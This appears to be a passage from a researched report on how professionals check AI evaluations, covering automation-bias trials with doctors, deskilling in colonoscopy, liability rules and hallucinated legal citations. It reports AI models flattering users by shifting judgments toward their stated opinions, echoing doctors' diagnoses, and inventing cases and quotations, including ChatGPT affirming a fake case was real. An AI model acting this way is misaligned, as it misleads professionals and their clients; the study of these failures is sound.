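Adding more critics does not necessarily help. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a particular security flaw, even though some had been instructed to argue against the finding. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

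Some AI criticism that looks invented is sound. In *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), researchers examined 100 AI criticisms of scientific papers that matched nothing on the official list of each paper's limitations. They judged 13 to be wrong. Another 20 repeated limitations the paper had already admitted, and 67 were valid or plausible points that the list had omitted or described more broadly. The researchers were marking their own system, which may have made them generous. Even so, a lawyer who dismisses every unexpected objection as invented will miss some valid ones.

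### What the remedies can do

A neutral request removes the opinion but can be too vague. Rodriguez's first request was much more neutral than his second, but much less useful. It helps to name the specific issues without suggesting the answers, as in "Would a court in this state enforce clause 14 against a claim for lost patient records?" *Grounded but Not Immune* supports this approach. It found that asking a judge to check has far less effect than telling it what is wrong, though the tests used records of AI systems' work, not legal letters.

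The user can also hide whose work it is. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) measures sycophancy by asking a model to judge the behaviour of an unnamed person, then presenting the same text as a message from the user to see whether the judgement changes. Similarly, the lawyer can submit the letter for marking as an unnamed lawyer's draft. *Sweet Talkers* cites a finding by Kim and Khashabi that models are significantly more likely to give way when a user offers an opinion as feedback in conversation than when the same material is part of an evaluation task. But a letter that argues for a higher cap still reveals which side its author is on, and a client's selection of facts can imply an unstated opinion.

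Telling the model to ignore an opinion or figure is less reliable than leaving it out of the prompt, so an examiner who wants an independent mark should remove last year's mark from the file. The evidence on anchoring, the pull of a given figure on a model's estimate, is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning models were less susceptible, and another, by Lou and Sun, in which stronger GPT models were still anchored even when told to ignore the figure or to reason step by step. As the paper's title indicates, asking for several estimates instead of one does not reduce bias uniformly either.

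Asking for both sides would have fixed Rodriguez's second request by bringing in the testimony he had not asked for. But that wording has its own assumption, that both sides have something worth saying. A model asked for three arguments on each side will probably give three even for a hopeless case. The lawyer therefore needs to ask which arguments would decide the matter and what supports each one, then weigh the answer instead of counting points.

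A recruiter comparing two candidates can repeat the request with the order reversed, as in Vardi and Sedoc's tests. If the winner changes, the recruiter can treat the pair as a tie and read both CVs. A fixed correction for order would not work, because the models in the hiring study favoured the last candidate and those in the gatekeeping study favoured the first. Four candidates can appear in 24 orders, so scoring each candidate separately is more practical, provided the firm has tested what a given score means for that model and job. Reversing the order also leaves other biases in place. Gemma still chose the Global North in 85% of cases after AlDahoul and colleagues averaged the two orders.

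Professionals need to check a model's criticism outside the conversation, because the model may have invented it. Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the model's corrected version through tests. If the original already passes, the alleged fault is doubtful. A lawyer can ask the model which clause or judgment contradicts the letter, then read that clause or judgment. It also makes sense to tell the model that "no serious fault" is an acceptable answer. However, the plain yes-or-no question also allowed that answer, and both models in the table still rejected about a quarter of the correct programs.

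The lawyer can test the request before relying on the reply. MagicSchool's staff recommend keeping a set of severe cases that should always fail, so that making an evaluator more lenient does not make it useless. The lawyer could try the same request on two other letters, one that experienced colleagues consider sound and one with a planted mistake, such as a cap of twenty-four months' fees where the contract has twelve. If the model criticises both letters about equally and misses the wrong figure, its criticism of the real letter deserves little weight.

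## Whether professionals notice when an AI evaluation is wrong

Some answers will be wrong however carefully the clinics' lawyer words a request, and the lawyer has to notice which. Most plans for using AI in professional work depend on this kind of checking, but AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, points out that people don't always review AI output effectively and consistently. Much of the evidence comes from doctors. In experiments, they often did better with sound AI advice than without it, but they also followed a good deal of bad advice.

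### Doctors trained to question AI

Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their answers critically. In the trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and could also open a recommendation from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the advice, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

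Doctors marked the answers without knowing which group they came from, scoring the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (margin of error 8.3 to 19.7). For the most likely diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. The trial's registration, which MedPath reproduces, gives full marks on this part for the most accurate diagnosis and half marks for a reasonable alternative.

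These averages understate the harm from a wrong recommendation, because three of the second group's six recommendations were sound. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. Scores also varied more in the second group, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7, as one would expect if doctors did well on some cases and badly on others.

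The researchers attribute the gap to *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Training did not prevent this bias. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether it did. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show that doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

The effect in ordinary practice depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose sound advice adds *g* points to a doctor's score and flawed advice leaves the score 28 points lower than sound advice would. If a share *p* of the recommendations is flawed, then

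average gain from the advice = *g* − 28*p*.

If *g* is 7, the advice helps on average as long as fewer than a quarter of the recommendations are wrong. A hospital might still reject a tool that meets this threshold, because the average gives a missed heart attack the same weight as a missed sprain. A doctor whose tool is nearly always right also has less reason to check it than the doctors in the trial had, and so may be more likely to miss each error.

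### Warning lights

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the same group (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested a way to make doctors more careful. They split 72 doctors with AI training into two groups and gave them six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, both groups received three flawed recommendations. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, followed by an accuracy rating for each recommendation and a coloured light.

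The rating was an average from three models of different families. The light was red for ratings below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange for ratings at or above it but below 100%, and green only for 100%. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though with the margin of error the gain could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Since the doctors saw the test results and the light together, the trial can't show which one helped.

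The light probably performed better on the planted errors than it would in a hospital. ChatGPT had not made these errors itself, so there was no particular reason to expect the same errors from the other three models. When ChatGPT misjudges a difficult case on its own, models trained on similar text may misjudge it too, and the light could turn green for a wrong diagnosis.

Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so a doctor had good reason to take a red light seriously. Suppose instead that five recommendations in 100 are wrong, and that the light turns red for 90% of those and for 10% of the sound ones. It will turn red about 14 times, and nine or ten of those recommendations will be sound. Doctors who discover this may start to ignore the light.

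### Experience and training

Automation bias predates language models. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and put each into a standard category according to how suspicious it looked. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, and some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Sánchez (2026) includes the experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

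| Radiologists' experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced did far worse than when it was correct. The three experience groups performed almost identically when the suggestion was correct, so a head of department who looked only at those cases could not tell which radiologists would catch the AI's mistakes.

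*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar problem in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom worked without AI. The researchers designed one task so that GPT-4 would be likely to get it wrong. The consultants had to advise a company on its brands using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the notes contained details that changed what the figures meant.

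Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants reached the correct answer. About 70% did with GPT-4, and about 60% did with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. So professionals can do worse with AI than alone, which the trials in Pakistan could not establish. The introduction may have made the consultants more confident in the tool without making them better at judging its answers. A current model might well solve this case, but professionals could still do worse with it on a case it gets wrong.

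### Sound advice that doctors did not use

Professionals also do worse when they reject correct advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. A doctor who had pasted each case into GPT-4 and copied its answer would probably have scored higher than most colleagues who used their own judgement.

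Some of the doctors may never have obtained good answers from the model. Nearly a third of the participants had not used generative AI before, and the researchers suggested that inexperience with prompting was part of the problem. Other doctors may have seen the correct diagnosis and preferred their own. Better prompts would help the first group but do little for the second.

Later results have been more favourable. LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, reports another of the group's trials, of 58 doctors with 20 hours of AI training. Those who used GPT-4o scored 71%, compared with 43% for those who used conventional online resources. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from training. The AI alone again outscored doctors who used it, but the doctors did better in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and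 context that the AI seemed to have missed.

Always following the model would therefore have been a mistake in nearly a third of the cases, but ignoring it would have been wrong in many of the others. Sánchez concludes in a review that AI has not improved doctors' open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but counts only one randomised trial on the question, by Goh and colleagues. The Lahore result suggests otherwise. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which compares several of these trials, suggests that AI may help more when doctors have had training or the software is designed for collaboration.

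### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

The disappointing result with GPT-4 prompted some of the same researchers to redesign the software. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a doctor. It was told to analyse the case independently, set out where it and the doctor agreed or disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 American doctors worked through up to six of the written cases from the earlier trial. Nearly all specialised in internal medicine, and just over half were still in training.

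The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to two groups. In the AI-first group, doctors pasted the case into the system and read its diagnoses before answering. In the AI-second group, doctors first answered using ordinary sources such as medical databases and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and decided whether to revise those answers. Doctors who didn't know where each answer came from did the marking.

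| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better than doctors with conventional resources. AI alone had the highest average, but its score was not significantly different from that of the doctors who used AI. The 75% is the AI-second group's average before they saw the system's output, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case twice rather than from the AI. A second look can't explain the AI-first group's gain, but that gain comes from comparing different doctors.

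The overall difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points or more. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 16.

That seems to count against asking the professional to go first. However, the AI alone outscored unaided doctors on these cases, so anything that drew doctors towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. When Qazi and colleagues planted errors, following the AI lowered scores. The better order may depend on how accurate the model is at the particular kind of work, and the clinics' lawyer may not know how accurate it is.

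The system also made some answers worse. In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8% of the total). All but one of the 12 fell by a single point out of four, though a point could represent a wrong test or a less accurate diagnosis. About 96% of participants said that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, so doctors whose answers got worse were likely to feel more confident in them.

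One participant, a doctor, did catch an error. The system had described a patient as having a fever, but the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. When the doctor objected, the system agreed. Rereading the case was enough to expose this mistake, but it would not have exposed a wrongly ranked diagnosis.

Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory. The written cases supplied the patient's history and test results, so doctors did not have to decide what to ask. Doctors who volunteer for a study of AI may also like AI more than their colleagues do.

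### When the model has seen the doctor's answer

A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis first may anchor on it. The person running the sessions noticed the same effect in reverse in the AI-second group, where the system's supposedly independent analysis often closely resembled what the doctor had just pasted in.

The researchers took 29 sets of doctors' answers on two of the cases and compared them with two kinds of list from the system: those it wrote after seeing the doctor's answers, and those it wrote for other participants without seeing any doctor's opinion. Each doctor had named three possible diagnoses, and the system always listed five. The system's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses for 48% of the sets when it had seen the doctor's answers, and for 3% (one of the 29) when it had not seen any doctor's opinion. For the recommended next steps, the corresponding figures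 were 52% and 24%.

The instructions had told the system to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's, but the doctor's opinion was already in the conversation.

In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a model working independently contradicted about 90 of the professional's 100 wrong answers. If it instead repeated the professional's answer 45% of the time, it would contradict only about 50. About 40 warnings would become false confirmations, which may do more harm than having no second opinion.

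The real loss may be smaller than that. The system could include a doctor's diagnosis in a list of five without endorsing it, and the list still had two places for something the doctor had missed. The AI-second group also improved after seeing the system's answers. The researchers devised this comparison after the trial, took the sample from only two cases and used GPT-4o to decide whether the diagnoses matched. A difference of 14 lists to one in samples of 29 is still too large to dismiss as chance, but it is weak evidence of how strong the effect would be with other cases or newer models.

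Neither group in the trial had an independent second opinion, because either the doctor or the AI had always seen the other's answer first. A doctor who also wants the AI to compare the two answers could keep them separate until both are complete, then paste them into a new conversation.

### Fifteen seconds with a report

Doctors in a busy clinic have less time to question AI than volunteers in an experiment. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before the appointment, two-thirds of the patients talked for about three and a half minutes to a chatbot that ran on a small GPT-4 model. It asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with suggested tests and a preliminary diagnosis. For the other patients, the specialist received only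 their age and sex.

To check whether the specialists were copying the chatbot, the researchers trained a classifier to tell from a specialist's notes whether the patient had used it. The classifier did little better than guessing. They also found no significant difference between the two groups of patients in the notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They call this "compelling evidence" that the specialists were not directly adopting the chatbot's content.

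The doctors' notes are weak evidence of whether they copied the chatbot's diagnoses. The chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the doctor's in 66.7% of cases and conflicted with it in at most 5.7%. In the rest, the doctor had left that part of the notes blank. The two therefore agreed in at least 92% of the cases that could be compared, though the standard was loose and also counted a match with one of several accepted possibilities. If the doctors would mostly have reached the same conclusions anyway, copying would be hard to detect in the notes.

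The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, which was too little time to examine its reasoning and may have been too little for it to influence them. Nearly two-thirds of them called the chatbot useful for their decisions, and most of those doctors singled out its diagnostic suggestions. Useful suggestions would probably have had some effect, unless they mainly saved time or reassured doctors about decisions they had already made.

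Consultations with patients who had used the chatbot alone were 29% shorter, at 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4. Patients found communication easier, and the specialists valued the reports. But doctors also had about 76 seconds less to discover that the chatbot had misunderstood something. The trial is evidence that a chatbot can speed up a clinic without a detectable change in what doctors write. Tao and colleagues did not plant errors in the reports, however, so they could not measure how many the doctors would have caught.

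### Whether skills fade

A professional notices a wrong evaluation partly by knowing what a right one looks like. If regular use of AI weakens that knowledge, a doctor or lawyer who catches most errors today may catch fewer in a few years.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using AI to highlight suspicious growths. The software analysed images and was not a language model. It was on for some days and off for others, so the study could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after its introduction.

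Before they began using AI in colonoscopies, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did on days without it. All the doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and had become less motivated and focused without it.

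The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. The decline remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the adjustment could not account for unrecorded differences. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

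Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, fewer than before they had it. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is odd for software that had raised detection in randomised trials. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case some of the apparent loss of skill was not real. Another explanation, from Budzyń and colleagues, is that regular use of AI may have weakened the unaided doctors in the earlier trials as well, making the software look more helpful than it was.

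In a reply published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which a doctor who has reliable detection software practises detection less and attends more to other parts of the examination. They think reallocation is harmless as long as the doctor can still manage when the software is unavailable or wrong. Most people can no longer do long division quickly and are no worse off, but a pilot may have to land without the autopilot. Another reply in the same exchange raised the concern that trainees who wait for the software's markings may never learn to search properly. Budzyń and two colleagues answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

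In June 2026, a prospective study found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
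|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a moderate decline but not one as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies counted different things. The evidence on the inexperienced doctors is weaker because some of them did very few examinations in the last phase. They were also gaining experience over the two years, which could have hidden a decline.

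Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the software is removed. If so, it could still persist in a hospital that keeps its AI, since its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

Spotting a polyp is different from weighing a legal argument. A lawyer's judgement might last longer than the vigilance needed to spot polyps because it draws on years of varied cases, or it might fade unnoticed because nobody counts the risks a lawyer overlooks. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular work with the AI switched off. A law firm could similarly have its lawyers review a few contracts a month without AI, then compare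 their notes with those of a senior colleague who has read the same contracts.

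## Who is responsible, and how AI output is checked in practice

In law, medicine and auditing, the person who signs the work is responsible for it, whatever tools they used. If a lawyer representing clinics accepts a liability cap because an AI model rated it reasonable, and the clinics then lose millions, the lawyer is responsible for that advice. Courts can easily enforce this rule against invented citations, because anyone can look them up. A bad evaluation is harder to catch, because checking it can take as long as making it.

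### The rule in three professions and in the EU

The American Bar Association applied the rule to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Williams (2026) explains in *From Process to Evidence* that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of a tool's abilities and limits, and must check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. Earlier tests of the tool may justify lighter checks. Under the opinion, a lawyer may start from a model's analysis but may not rely on the model alone for work that needs professional judgement, such as advising a client or negotiating a claim. The clinics' lawyer could therefore ask a model whether the cap is acceptable, but could not forward the answer without reviewing it.

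Newer court rules are more specific about citations. Since June 2026, New York state court judges have been able to adopt a model rule that requires anyone filing a document written with AI to "carefully review" it and make sure it contains no fabricated cases or statutes. A signature certifies the review, and the rule also covers people without a lawyer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions another state's new rule, which requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. The errors named in these rules are mostly retrieval errors.

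In guidance issued in April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised that a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a medical reason for the treatment. The AI's recommendation is not enough, even if the patient recovers. The Federation also advised that a doctor who departs from the recommendation should record why. This is sensible, but it could make agreeing with the AI the easier choice on a busy day.

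International Standard on Auditing 220 makes the partner in charge of an audit responsible for its quality, and its guidance lists automation bias as something that can weaken an auditor's scepticism. In June 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council reported that the six largest audit firms were not formally monitoring how their automated tools, including AI, affected audit quality.

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems as well as the people who use them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the Act treats a system as high-risk if its purpose is to help a judicial authority research, interpret or apply the law. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, fall outside this category. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and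 disregard or reverse their output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so a court needs to check which date applies to it and its supplier. A signature alone does not ensure that the person signing has the training and authority to disagree with the system, and the Act deals with this problem.

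### Invented citations

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers filed a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had said yes. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them $5,000. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, provided lawyers check what they file.

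In *Ayinde* (June 2025), the High Court in England decided two cases involving citations to authorities that did not exist. In one, a barrister had cited five in a housing claim. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI, and 18 of the cases cited were non-existent. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, and warned that the most serious breaches could lead to contempt proceedings or referral to the police. Tribunals have since extended the guidance to people without lawyers. ICAEW's *Use of AI criticised in tax case* describes a taxpayer who cited three invented decisions and dropped them when the tax authority could not find them.

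Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in legal filings. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The quarterly count has fallen from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits the decline mainly to better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

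Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. But in late December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, he has added more than 200 older cases since then, and the latest quarters will probably grow too. The database also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it includes only errors that a court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write.

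Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 judgments from 2026 in England and Wales that mention undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI. A senior crown prosecutor also cited an invented case in the High Court. The case apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in guestposter's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). Professionals can therefore rely on AI without choosing to use it.

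Other errors look like ordinary legal writing. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. The first two are failures of evaluation, and they are unlikely to appear in a database of court decisions because judges seldom comment on arguments that a lawyer should have made.

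### Two withdrawn rulings and a disclosed one

In 2025, two American federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors in them. Between them, the rulings contained misquoted state law, references to people who did not appear in the case and invented quotations (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*). Wingate's clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool (ABA Journal, *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*). A law school intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out*, 2025).

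Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that both judges' offices already had a review process, but neither ruling had gone through it. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft and a printed copy of every case it cites. Neals has banned clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions and added more levels of review. Requiring printed copies would expose an invented case immediately, but someone still has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the ruling.

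An English tax judge, Christopher McNall, left a much better record of what he had and had not delegated to AI. The First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) concerned eleven appeals over offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake, but McNall only had to decide which documents the tax authority should disclose. The parties set out their positions in five written submissions, there was no hearing, and he did not have to judge anyone's honesty.

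McNall disclosed that he had used AI mainly to summarise the documents, through a private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat provided by the judiciary. He treated the summaries as first drafts, satisfied himself that they were accurate and did not use AI for legal research. The evaluation, which he described as "weighing-up the arguments, and framing the terms of the order", was entirely his own.

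Nobody outside McNall's office can confirm how he checked the summaries, although five submissions are few enough to read in full. The ruling is better evidence of his judgement, because readers can test its reasons against the parties' arguments without knowing what Copilot wrote. He doubted the authority's search for several reasons, including that the taxpayers held eight documents missing from its list. He ordered a new search and narrowed two of the taxpayers' requests. He refused another, for internal papers, because officials' opinions about the tax scheme would not show whether the gains were taxable.

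### A consultant's report

Consultants answer to clients, who can demand their money back, rather than to a judge who can sanction them. In 2025 Deloitte gave the Australian government a report, costing about A$440,000, on the system that penalises benefit recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and repaid part of its fee. Yuvaraj (2025), in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, sees the refund as a prototype for negligence claims over AI-generated advice.

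The government department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. The recommendations may well be sound, since an expert can reach the right conclusion and cite a bad source for it. But the references were supposed to let readers judge the recommendations for themselves, and once some turned out to be invented, readers had to check the rest or trust Deloitte.

### What a check costs

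Whether AI saves a professional any effort depends on the cost of checking its work as well as the time it saves. As a simple approximation, measured in hours,

net gain = time to do the work oneself − checking time − (chance of a missed error × its cost).

Suppose the clinics' lawyer needs authorities on limits of liability. A search would take four hours, but a model supplies twenty citations in a minute. Checking them at three minutes each takes an hour, saving three hours. If there is a 2% chance that the check misses an error that would take 50 hours to fix, the expected loss is one hour and the net saving is two.

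Suppose the lawyer asks the model whether the clinics should sign the contract. Reaching a view without the model takes four hours of reading. Fully checking the model's answer takes just as long, because the lawyer has to read the same papers. The net gain is 4 − 4 = 0 hours, and any error that both the model and the lawyer miss turns that into a loss.

The lawyer could check for only one hour. If the model's advice is seriously wrong 10% of the time and the short check catches half of those errors, 5% get through. If each missed error wastes 20 hours, the average net gain is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 hours. If each wastes 200 hours, the average is 4 − 1 − 10 = −7, a loss of seven hours. Relying on the short check saves time on average only if a missed error wastes less than 60 hours.

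This calculation assumes that a lawyer working alone makes no mistakes. If the lawyer also gave seriously wrong advice 5% of the time, and those mistakes were equally costly, the short check would save three hours at no extra risk, however high the stakes. The comparison therefore requires error rates for both the professional and the model, and few firms have either.

Using AI for a second opinion usually saves no time on the task itself, because the professional still does all the reading. But suppose comparing the two answers takes an extra half hour and reduces the chance of a serious mistake from 5% to 3%. If the mistake would waste 200 hours, the comparison prevents an expected loss of four hours, for a net gain of 3.5 hours.

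The effort a check takes also depends on the kind of mistake. The first two columns of the table follow Hicks, and the third applies them to the clinics' contract.

| Mistake | What catches it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | A free citation database | Look up a case that supposedly voids such caps |
| Real case that does not support the point | Reading the case | Find that it concerned a lost parcel, not lost data |
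| Case that a court has since overturned | A citator, a service that tracks later decisions | See that a higher court reversed it |
| Weak or missing argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the dispute | Notice that nobody has mentioned the clinics' insurance |

Williams similarly distinguishes errors of commission, which are present in the text, from errors of omission, which a lawyer can find only by redoing the work.

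### The verification-value paradox

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, proposes that any gain in efficiency from AI brings "a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" the output, which often leaves a negligible net value for lawyers. He argues that models can't determine whether a statement is true, and that users can't see how they reach an answer. Lawyers must not mislead a court, so they have to verify everything. Yuvaraj presents the paradox as a hypothesis and does not rule out AI in all legal work.

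Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from a blank page. It also criticises Yuvaraj for offering no measurements of how long lawyers take, though it offers few itself. A practising lawyer answered in the comments that an invented case can take a long time to rule out because there is nothing to find, and that AI may omit material as well as invent it.

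Both sides have a point, but about different tasks. Checking a citation against a database takes minutes, however long it would have taken to find the case, so AI can save a lot of time. Hicks describes a tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in a public collection and flags those it cannot find, which answers much of the complaint about invented cases. Yuvaraj's argument is strongest for evaluation, where a proper check often means doing the work again. An unmonitored shortcut may still look efficient there because the lawyer has moved the cost into the last term of the equation.

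Another reply is that people can check AI output selectively. *Retire the verify button* recommends measuring how often a model is wrong, giving most attention to outputs that could do serious harm, and checking a random sample of the rest. Lawyers in large disputes already do something similar when AI sorts documents for disclosure. They check samples from each category before deciding what to hand over, according to *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026).

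A lawyer who checks *n* randomly chosen items and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. If 60 random entries from a table of 1,000 contract dates are all correct, the error rate is probably below 5%, but that could still mean nearly 50 wrong dates. Checking 300 entries and finding no errors would lower the limit to about 1%. That may be good enough for a reminder system, where someone will probably notice a wrong date later, but not for a list of deadlines after which clients lose their right to sue.

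Williams objects that a legal document is a single piece of writing, not one item from a fixed collection, so a judgement about one document does not carry over to the next. A firm can't establish that its advice to the clinics is sound by sampling ten other letters, but it can estimate how often its lawyers and a particular tool make mistakes on letters of that kind. Williams himself wants tests that report error rates for each task. A sample can help the firm decide which tasks to give the tool, but the lawyer still has to examine the advice to the clinics.

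### Whether a signature secures responsibility

A signature identifies someone to blame, but the signer may have had little control over what went wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

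One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots who were used to automated flight suddenly had to take over with confusing information. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Elish does not deny these mistakes, but she argues that the system's design helped put the pilots in a position where they were likely to fail.

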